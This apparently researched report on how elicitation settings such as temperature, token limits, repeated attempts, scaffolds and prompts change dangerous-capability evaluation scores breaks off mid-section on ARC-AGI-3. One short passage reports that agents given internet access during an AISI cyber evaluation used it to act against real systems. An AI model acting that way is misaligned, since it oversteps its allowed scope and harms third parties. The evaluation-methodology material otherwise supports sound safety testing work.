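# Fixed versus per-task tuning of elicitation settings in AI capability evaluations

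## What elicitation settings are and four ways to choose them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or guiding a novice through making a chemical weapon. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades the results and reports a score, usually the fraction of tasks or runs that succeeded. The score depends on the model and on how the evaluator ran it: the instructions in the prompt, the software around the model, the time allowed and the number of tries. A setting is one full combination of these choices. Elicitation is the work done after training to bring out what a model can do, using better prompts, tools or software, or more computation.

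Some evaluations are sets of questions. DualChem, which Scale AI built with a US government centre for AI standards, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models on it and found that typical accuracy was around 50% and the best was around 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In other evaluations, the model works as an agent. It takes an action, such as running a command, receives the result, and continues until it finishes or runs out of budget. Settings matter for both kinds, but an agent has many more of them.

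### From a score to a threshold

Developers run these tests because they have committed to act on the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability in a tracked area needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. No automated test checks this directly, so OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached the level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results alongside other evidence and decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs closer study. These details may change, since OpenAI announced in August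 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more mechanical rule in a template policy for developers. A model counts as below the threshold only if it scores below the cutoff on every benchmark in a list. A few extra points from a better prompt on a single benchmark can therefore change its classification.

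Such a result can change how a developer handles a model. In August 2026 OpenAI said that preliminary test results for Astra, then unreleased, were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates models at each stage from training to release and requires a safety review before the next stage.

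OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity specifies part of a setting, because it concerns a "tool-augmented model". The same model without tools might fall well short of that level. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, includes the release of new agent software by third parties and the discovery of new elicitation methods among its reasons for testing a model again, although neither changes the model. A score of 40% therefore describes a model together with a setting, and a reader needs to know both to understand what it measures.

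### What a setting contains

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling parameters control how the software draws from those probabilities. Temperature makes the probabilities more even or less even. At temperatures close to 0, the software nearly always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often. Top-k limits the draw to the k most probable tokens. Top-p limits it to the smallest group of most-probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

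The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do, including any examples or advice. The scaffold is the software around the model, which gives it tools, manages how much of its earlier work stays in its input, and calls it repeatedly as it works through the task. Tools are programs the model can use, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser. Limits cap the tokens, messages, time or money the model may use. Many recent models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much intermediate reasoning the model does before it answers.

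Another setting is the number of attempts, where an attempt is one run of the model on one task from start to finish. Evaluators may average over ten attempts to get a more precise estimate of the success rate, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. They may instead count the task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. This measure, called pass@10, is usually higher than the success rate.

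Most of these components are ordinary fields in a configuration file. In Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, an evaluator can set the temperature, the maximum number of tokens, the scaffold, the number of repetitions, and caps on messages, time and cost. These can be set in several places, with later choices overriding earlier ones. In an example from AISI's *Task Configuration*, a task whose code sets the temperature to 0.5 runs at 0.0 because the person launching it enters that value. Two teams can thus run the same published benchmark on the same model under different settings. Leaving a field blank does not solve this. The *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks*, from the shared evaluation library Inspect Evals, advises against writing the temperature into a task, partly because doing so may stop users from relying on each model's default. This is reasonable for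 convenience, but an evaluator who specifies no temperature may be running every model at a different one.

Tools can change for reasons unrelated to measurement. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to mirror what an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI then tightened that access, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the new controls remove something an agent would have used, scores from before and after the change come from different settings, even if everything else stayed the same.

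A score also depends on which company serves the model and whether safeguards are on, though these choices are partly outside the elicitation setting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, recommends that evaluators record both, the company because different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For its threshold tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

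### Four policies

With this many components, an evaluator needs a policy for choosing among the combinations, and this section distinguishes four. All four should keep the grading the same. The International Network holds that scoring criteria and graders should always be comparable, but that how strictly to standardise the generation of answers depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

The simplest policy is a fixed setting, where the evaluator chooses one setting before the evaluation begins and uses it for every model on every task. The scores then measure how the models perform under that setting. They may be a poor measure of a model's capabilities if the setting doesn't suit the model, for example because the model handles the prescribed prompt format poorly.

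Under per-model tuning, the evaluator tries several settings on development tasks, which do not count towards the reported score, and picks the one under which the model does best. The evaluator then freezes that setting and uses it for all of the model's test tasks. Different models may end up with different prompts or temperatures. In METR's (2024) example protocol, the evaluator likewise elicits on the development tasks first, then runs the test tasks with an appropriate token budget and number of runs for each. The International Network suggests starting with 2 to 5 items for manual exploration, 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. It lists tuning on the data used for the final results among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

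In per-task tuning, the evaluator chooses a separate setting for each task and model. To avoid biasing the score, the evaluator makes some attempts at a task under each candidate setting, selects the setting with the most successes, and then makes fresh attempts under it. Only the fresh attempts count toward the reported score, so a lucky run during the search can't inflate it. The evaluator can still help the model too much, because a prompt rewritten for one task can contain a good part of the solution. Tuning the temperature poses less of this risk, since a temperature carries almost no information about how to solve a task.

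In after-the-fact selection, the evaluator runs each task under several settings and reports each task's highest score. This takes fewer runs than per-task tuning because it skips the fresh attempts, but the two methods can look identical in a table of results.

Actual procedures do not always fit into one of these categories. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) tells evaluators who have several versions of a model or scaffold to use the highest-performing one. They can run several versions and take the one that shows the highest capabilities, or justify the choice beforehand, for example with results on a relevant benchmark. Choosing by results on another benchmark is per-model tuning. Comparing the versions on the test tasks and reporting the best version's score is after-the-fact selection, done once for the whole test rather than for each task. METR described these recommendations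 as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

None of these policies is an agreed standard. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened its draft guidance for comment in January 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

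### An example without noise

The policies would give different results even if evaluators could measure everything perfectly, so they are not just better and worse ways of estimating a model's one true capability. Consider an example with invented figures, in which there are two models, X and Y, three tasks, and two candidate settings that differ only in temperature (0.3 or 1.0). Suppose we know every success rate exactly, as if the evaluator had made infinitely many attempts.

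| Model and temperature | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X at 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| X at 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| X, better temperature for each task | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.633 |
| Y at 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.533 |
| Y at 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.400 |
| Y, better temperature for each task | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.567 |

Y leads X 0.533 to 0.500 when the temperature is fixed at 0.3, but X leads 0.500 to 0.400 when it is fixed at 1.0. Both comparisons are fair in the sense that the two models ran under identical conditions. The ranking reverses because Y's average drops by 0.133 at the higher temperature. X's average is the same at both temperatures, although its results on the first two tasks change a great deal.

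With per-model tuning, X scores 0.500 whichever temperature the evaluator chooses from the development tasks. Y's score depends on those tasks. If they resemble the test tasks, the evaluator chooses a temperature of 0.3 and Y leads with 0.533. If they differ enough that the evaluator chooses 1.0, Y scores 0.400 and X leads. So even with perfect measurement, how well per-model tuning works depends on how closely the development tasks resemble the test tasks.

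Per-task tuning puts X ahead by 0.633 to 0.567. X gains 0.133 over its best single temperature because it scores best at a low temperature on task 1 and a high one on task 2. Y gains only 0.033 because a temperature of 0.3 was already the better choice for two of its three tasks. Per-task tuning favors a model with high best scores, even if they occur at different settings, whereas a fixed setting favors a model that does well on all the tasks at the same setting.

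A model has a success rate p(t, s) on task t under setting s. With a fixed setting, its score is the average of p(t, s) over all tasks for a single s. With perfect per-task tuning, its score is the average of the largest p(t, s) for each task. The tuned score is always at least as high as the fixed score, because the best available setting for each task does at least as well as any particular one. The two are equal only when the fixed setting is among the best on every task.

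The differences affect which models cross a threshold as well as how they rank. If the indicative threshold were 0.6, X would cross it only with the better temperature for each task, and Y would not cross it at all. If it were 0.55, both models would cross it, but only with per-task tuning. Which result to use depends on whether the evaluation is meant to rank models or to bound what an attacker could achieve.

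The table has no separate row for after-the-fact selection because it gives the same result as perfect per-task tuning when success rates are known exactly. The results differ only when evaluators have a limited number of attempts, as they always do in practice.

### Under-elicitation and selection bias

When scores come from limited attempts and effort, an evaluator can err in either direction. The International Network warns that evaluators may underestimate abilities that a model has but does not show under default settings, or may use an elicitation process that overfits.

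Under-elicitation is reporting a lower capability than the model would show under a setting that is realistically available. In the example, X solves task 2 in a fifth of its attempts when the temperature is fixed at 0.3, but could solve it in three fifths at a different temperature. If task 2 were the dangerous one, the evaluation would have missed most of the danger. The error can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

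What counts as "realistically available" is debatable because it depends on who might misuse the model and with what resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' policies on whether their elicitation was comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. One policy received 75% on this criterion for linking its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but the reviewers still wanted to know what resources the developer had assumed.

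Selection bias, by contrast, is the inflation that results when an evaluator reports the best of several noisy scores as if it were the only one. X's true success rate on task 3 is 0.5 at either temperature, but ten attempts at each might well produce four successes at one and seven at the other. An evaluator who chose the temperature after seeing these results would report 0.7.

Correcting a model's failures can also make its score too high. METR's guidelines let evaluators correct "spurious" failures, such as software bugs and refusals, even on the test tasks. METR acknowledges that this overestimates a model if evaluators mistake real failures for spurious ones. It also acknowledges that the procedure as a whole may still underestimate a model whose easily fixable limitations do not show up as specific failures. Both kinds of error can occur in the same evaluation. If an evaluator tries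 five poor prompts and reports the luckiest result, the poor prompts lower the score and the selection raises it, and readers cannot tell from the score alone which effect was larger.

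## Temperature, token limits and repeated attempts

The temperature, the token limit and the number of attempts are the easiest parts of a setting to tune, because they are numbers that an evaluator can change without rewriting a prompt or any code. They also affect one another. The best temperature for one attempt may be a poor choice for a hundred, and one long attempt uses tokens that could have gone to ten short ones.

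### Temperature, top-p and top-k

At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities at temperature T. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between the logits, and dividing by a large T shrinks them. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

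| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1.0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2.0 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

A stays the most probable token throughout, but the software picks other tokens more often as the temperature rises. C comes up about once in 63 draws at a temperature of 0.5 and about once in 5 at 2.0. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit. Whether rare tokens help depends on the task. A rare token might begin the only approach that works, or it might put a typo into an otherwise correct command.

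Top-k and top-p remove tokens from the draw, and the software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With top-k set to 1, only A remains, so temperature has no effect. Top-p can also hide the effect of temperature, though less obviously. Suppose top-p is 0.8 and the software applies the temperature first. At a temperature of 0.5, A alone has a probability of 0.867, which is already more than 0.8, so the software picks A every time. The same happens at every temperature below about 0.63. An evaluator who compared 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't matter for this model. At 1.0 and 2.0, top-p keeps A and B but still removes C, which a higher temperature would otherwise have made more common.

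If the software applies top-p before temperature, it keeps A and B at every temperature, and temperature changes only their relative probabilities. In real text the probabilities differ from one step to the next, so top-p rarely masks the effect of temperature completely. Still, a comparison of temperatures is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports top-p and top-k.

### Models that offer an effort level instead

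Users can no longer set these parameters on several recent models. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as removed for that model. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. For both models, OpenRouter ignores the values if a user sends them, so an evaluator who tried five temperatures through OpenRouter would get five scores from the same setting, and any differences between them would be noise.

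OpenAI's reasoning models work similarly. LiteLLM, whose software routes requests to different developers' models, reports that GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature setting while reasoning is on. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists effort levels from low to max but none that turns reasoning off, so the restriction probably always applies. A user's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, although GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its effort is set to "none". Most of this information comes from intermediaries and a forum user, and interfaces change, so an evaluator should check the developer's current reference page before planning a comparison.

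Instead of temperature, users can set the effort level, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes as a control over how many tokens Claude spends on a response. Repeated attempts at the same effort level still give different results, but users cannot directly control how much they differ.

Effort levels are also hard to compare across models. The default is high for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic, and medium for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI. Leaving the field blank puts the two models at different levels, as it can with temperature, and even levels with the same name may not involve the same amount of work. Anthropic advises users who run Opus 4.8 at its two highest effort levels to start with a maximum of 64,000 output tokens, so that the model has room to think and act. With a much smaller limit, raising the effort could lower the score.

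### Counting repeated attempts with pass@k

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An evaluator doesn't know p. Replacing it in the formula with the observed success rate c/n, from c successes in n attempts, gives too low a result on average when k is above 1. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so an unlucky sample lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky one raises it.

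The standard estimator avoids the problem by counting. Imagine drawing k of the n recorded attempts at random, without replacement. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate is the share of draws with at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Any k of the recorded attempts are independent, so each draw of k has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. The fraction of all possible draws that contain only failures therefore has expected value (1 − p)^k, which makes the estimator unbiased. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, 21 of the 252 possible draws contain only failures, giving 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Using 0.3 for p in the first formula would give 0.832.

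An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. A model whose true success rate is 0.3 will sometimes succeed only once in ten attempts, and the estimate of pass@5 is then 0.5. If it succeeds five times, the estimate is 0.996. The evaluator should also calculate pass@k separately for each task and then average the results. If one task has a success rate of 0.6 and another has a rate of 0, five attempts at each would solve about half of the tasks on average, but calculating pass@5 from their average success rate of 0.3 would give 83%.

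Pass@k matches what an attacker could do only if the attacker can recognise a success. It also rewards guessing. Wu and colleagues increased the number of attempts at competition mathematics problems from 1,024 to 13,312 and got more correct answers. They then had GPT-5 check the reasoning, and it found that the additional solutions were invalid. The extra attempts had only given the model more chances to guess the right number.

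### Why the best temperature can rise with k

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, at different temperatures. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) reports that they found the best temperature for one model was about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The usual explanation is that a higher temperature makes attempts more varied, and variety helps more when there are many attempts.

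That explanation is incomplete. If attempts are independent, pass@k on a single task depends only on p, the success rate on one attempt, and always rises with it, so the same temperature is best for every k. The best temperature can change with k only when the evaluator chooses one temperature for several tasks that respond to it differently.

Jeong gives an example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. The success rate at temperature t is 0.60 − 0.30t on the easy tasks and 0.25 + 0.15t on the hard ones. For a single attempt, the best temperature is 0, because a higher temperature lowers the success rate on easy tasks twice as much as it raises the rate on hard ones. For ten attempts, the best temperature is about 0.67. Going from 0 to 0.67 lowers pass@1 from 0.425 to 0.375 but raises pass@10 from 0.972 to 0.990. With ten attempts, the model will almost certainly solve the easy tasks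 even at the lower success rate. Most of the remaining failures are on hard tasks, where the higher temperature helps.

The best temperature can also fall with more attempts. In another of Jeong's examples, where four fifths of the tasks are hard and all tasks respond strongly to temperature, it falls from 1 for a single attempt to 0.72 for three. Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if a higher temperature helps proportionally more, or hurts proportionally less, on tasks the model currently solves less often, and if each curve of pass@k against temperature has a single peak. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't establish how often real models meet these conditions.

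In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four open models with up to 20 billion parameters on coding problems, mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about what other people believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question had a single best temperature, either 0 or a positive value, and this temperature differed from question to question.

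The gains were modest, so this is a weaker case for per-task tuning than it sounds. Orly and colleagues calculated the best way to divide k attempts among temperatures. This mix beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared when they let the single temperature vary with k.

Part of the reason is that spreading attempts over several temperatures wastes many of them. Suppose two tasks each have a success rate of 0.04 at their own best temperature and almost 0 at the other's, while a compromise temperature gives a success rate of 0.025 on both. With 40 attempts per task, the compromise solves each task with probability 0.64. Making 20 attempts at each task's best temperature lowers this to 0.56, because half of the attempts at each task use the wrong temperature. Splitting the attempts does better only if the success rate at a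 task's best temperature is more than about twice the rate at the compromise. Orly and colleagues found that the useful temperature ranges of different questions usually overlap enough for a compromise to work.

The other part of the reason is that, for a given number of attempts k, only some tasks affect the choice of temperature. With 100 attempts, a model will solve a task with a per-attempt success rate of 0.5 at almost any sensible temperature, and will almost never solve one with a rate of 0.00001. The tasks that matter are those that need roughly k attempts for a good chance of success. Orly and colleagues tested an implication of this by choosing temperatures on sets of questions with distorted mixes of difficulty. Even for the most distorted sets, about 90% of the choices reduced performance on the original mix by less than 10%.

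This is encouraging for per-model tuning, which depends on development tasks that resemble the test tasks. For temperature, a mismatch in difficulty may do little harm as long as the evaluator tunes for the same k that the final score will use. A mismatch in the type of task could be more serious, but these experiments did not test it. They also covered only single answers from fairly small models. The results may not carry over to agents, because one unlucky token can affect everything that follows in a long series of actions. A 2025 joint test by government institutes varied temperature for agents.

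### How scores grow with the token limit

Evaluators don't need to run a separate test for every token limit. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models a large limit and recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at any smaller limit is then the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. Plotting this share against the number of tokens gives a curve rather than a single score. This assumes the model would have worked the same way under the smaller limit, which may not be true of an agent that can see its budget and shortens its work when the budget is small.

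McFadyen and colleagues compared the limits that evaluators usually set on five public benchmarks with much higher ones. The table gives the average gain across six models. Where the usual limit is a range, the table uses the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
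| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work in a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Clinical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains in software engineering are partly due to the usual limits already being high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual limit is small, but raising it more than 600-fold barely changed performance.

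These curves also include some of the effect of repeated attempts, because McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers within one run and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. In half of each model's runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a higher token limit added 15.5 points with this feedback, which showed the model when to keep trying, and 8.3 points without it.

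In cybersecurity, raising the token limit has clearly improved success rates. AISI and the security company Irregular ran their private cyber tasks with much larger limits than usual and published the results in March 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 5.4 points would require a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A single run at 50 million cost about $10 on average, so the main expense comes from repeating many tasks many times.

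### Finding the point where more tokens stop helping

McFadyen and colleagues measure how steep the curve is at its right-hand end. If y(L) is the score in percentage points at the highest limit tested, L, the slope is

g = [y(L) − y(L/2)] / log₁₀ 2

which expresses the gain over the last doubling as points per tenfold increase in tokens. When g is below 1, they treat the curve as having levelled off. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, this means that doubling the limit added less than 0.3 points.

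The rule is a sensible way to describe a curve but a fragile test. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one more successful attempt adds 0.2 points, so one success in the second half of the token range leaves the curve "level" and two make it "still rising". On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts per curve, a single late success adds 1.7 points, which is enough to count as growth. An evaluator basing a decision on the rule should first calculate the uncertainty in g and check that the curve didn't level off because of a time limit or because the model ran out of room for its earlier work.

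Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the token limit is so tight that almost every attempt fails. It falls as the limit rises, then increases again once most of the additional tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point, but capability may keep growing beyond it. For example, if raising the limit increases the average cost of an attempt from $3 to $10 and the success rate from 20% to 30%, the cost per success rises from $15 to $33. The lower limit is cheaper, but an evaluator who stopped there would miss a third of the successes. The cheapest limit is useful for estimating what an attack would cost. For an upper estimate of what a model can do, the evaluator has to keep raising the limit until the success rate stops rising or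 the budget is spent.

### Why newer models keep improving for longer

Older models often lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake, so further tokens only prolonged a failed attempt. Newer models recover more often, so they can make use of additional tokens. On FrontierMath, the curves for the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earliest, while those for later models generally kept rising. McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the progress between generations to solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. The newer models also needed fewer tokens per solution on four of six benchmarks, which by itself would make their curves level off sooner. The point where extra tokens stop helping therefore need not rise on every benchmark, and on HealthBench all six models levelled off within the usual limit.

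Harder tasks also tend to need more tokens. On cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are where a newer model would show its advantage. No model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

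The token limit has a large effect on measured progress. AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend in time horizons for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one because the longest task in AISI's suite in May 2026 took 12 hours, so the estimate was probably extrapolated from a fitted curve.

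AISI nevertheless kept the 2.5-million-token limit for tracking progress over time. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledged that the limit understates what the models can do, but explained that it keeps results comparable across models and that, without it, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. Even under the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. A fixed limit can keep a test informative when it would otherwise be too easy for the best models, but the result describes performance with a restricted number of tokens. Someone deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold also needs results at the higher limit.

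### Comparing settings at equal cost

More tokens and more attempts both raise the score, so tuning can appear to work merely because it spent more. Suppose an evaluator is considering five settings whose true success rates on one task are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, and is currently using the one at 0.20. One attempt at each setting produces at least one success with probability

1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.65) = 0.689

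A single attempt at the original setting succeeds with probability 0.20, so five attempts would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. Trying each of the five settings once instead adds less than 2 points, so most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from making more attempts, not from varying the settings. Finding the best setting adds much more, because five attempts with a success rate of 0.35 would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.65⁵ = 0.884.

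Wu and colleagues tested small Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and counted a problem as solved if any attempt at any temperature solved it. The average score across five benchmarks was 7.3 points higher than at a temperature of 0.6 alone, but it took about twelve times as many attempts. They also compared the two approaches at about equal compute, for one model on one mathematics competition. Additional attempts at a single temperature solved no more problems, while the mix of temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems, a gain of 6.67 points.

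They also describe a problem that the model solved twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. This is weak evidence of a real difference between the temperatures, because if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both, a run of 1,024 attempts would still produce no successes about one time in seven.

Comparisons between different numbers of attempts should usually keep total tokens equal, since attempts can differ greatly in length. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the full token budget for each benchmark with ten attempts that each had a tenth of it. Splitting the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 0.417 to 0.606, but on FrontierMath only from 0.625 to 0.653. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with the ten shorter attempts. A rule such as "always use ten attempts" would therefore favour some models over others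 even with equal total budgets.

Searching for a good setting also takes attempts. In the five-setting example, trying each setting ten times would take 50 attempts. Someone who only wanted to solve that task once would almost certainly have solved it during the search, and 50 attempts at the original 0.20 would almost certainly have solved it as well. When a task can easily be repeated, per-task tuning therefore adds almost nothing to what repeated attempts would achieve. It can add more when the success rate of a single attempt matters, for example because an attacker who fails once is caught. With per-model tuning, the evaluator searches once and uses the result for all the tasks that follow.

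## How scaffolds, prompts and tools change the reported score

On some tests, replacing the scaffold has changed the same model's score by more than 30 points. Scaffolds, prompts and tools consist of text and code, so they have no range of values to try, as a temperature does. The text can also include advice about the tasks.

### What a scaffold does at each step

On each pass through an agent's loop, the scaffold builds the model's input, carries out the action specified in the model's output, shortens the history if it is too long, and checks whether the run should end. Any of these steps can cause a model to fail a task it could otherwise have completed.

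A scaffold adds its own instructions to those of the task, and the two may conflict. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports such a conflict in AssistantBench, a test of web research. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the model couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". As a result, models sometimes submitted their explanation for not answering as the answer, which lowered their accuracy.

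Next, the scaffold has to recognise the requested action, run it and return the output. A model may choose the right action and still fail because it writes the request in a format the scaffold doesn't accept. An open-source agent that METR tested in 2024 performed very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. Working scaffolds can also break later. Kapoor and colleagues describe how several scaffolds broke at once when OpenAI removed one option from its interface for two models. Some scaffolds fail without an error message, so the result looks like a failure by the model.

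A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold has to shorten the history. It may delete the oldest messages or replace them with a summary (compaction). Deletion is simpler, but it may remove the only record of what the model has already tried.

The run ends when the model submits its work or the budget runs out. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), GPT-5 often finished its runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, by writing a short report and offering to do more work. The test was fully automated, so there was no user to accept the offer.

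Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search agent logs from three benchmarks. They found that in about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles caused less than 40% of the failures.

### Repairing a defect and fitting a scaffold to the tasks

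A repair removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, METR rescored some correct answers from its Codex and Claude Code runs after finding that the scoring code had rejected them for extra spaces or line breaks. Fitting a scaffold to the tasks means adding something that helps with those tasks in particular, such as a hint about strategy or a tool chosen with the tasks in mind. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same change would make sense for a completely different set of tasks, which is true of accepting extra line breaks but not of a hint about how to solve a maze.

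A scaffold can be fitted to a benchmark so closely that the score no longer depends on the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that tests general reasoning in AI. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. Fitting can also happen by accident. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results for one scaffold on a customer-service benchmark after finding that the scaffold's prompt included examples from the benchmark.

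Elicitation settings are usually fitted to tasks in less obvious ways. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds aimed at three of its public games, then tried the scaffolds on the rest of the public set. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one of these scaffolds. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. ARC Prize concluded that success with such scaffolds does not carry over to unseen games. However, neither game was among the three targets, so the scaffold did carry over to one of them. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the first game would have greatly overestimated the model's score on the second.

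A scaffold can also be fitted to a model, using features that the model was trained with but no information about the tasks. Such fitting was the main issue in a public disagreement between OpenAI and ARC Prize in 2026.

### One model, two scaffolds: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games without being told the rules or the goal. It tests general reasoning, not dangerous capabilities. The score depends on how many actions the model needs, so it isn't a success rate. For each level, the software divides a human baseline's action count by the model's and squares the result, up to a cap. A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on it.

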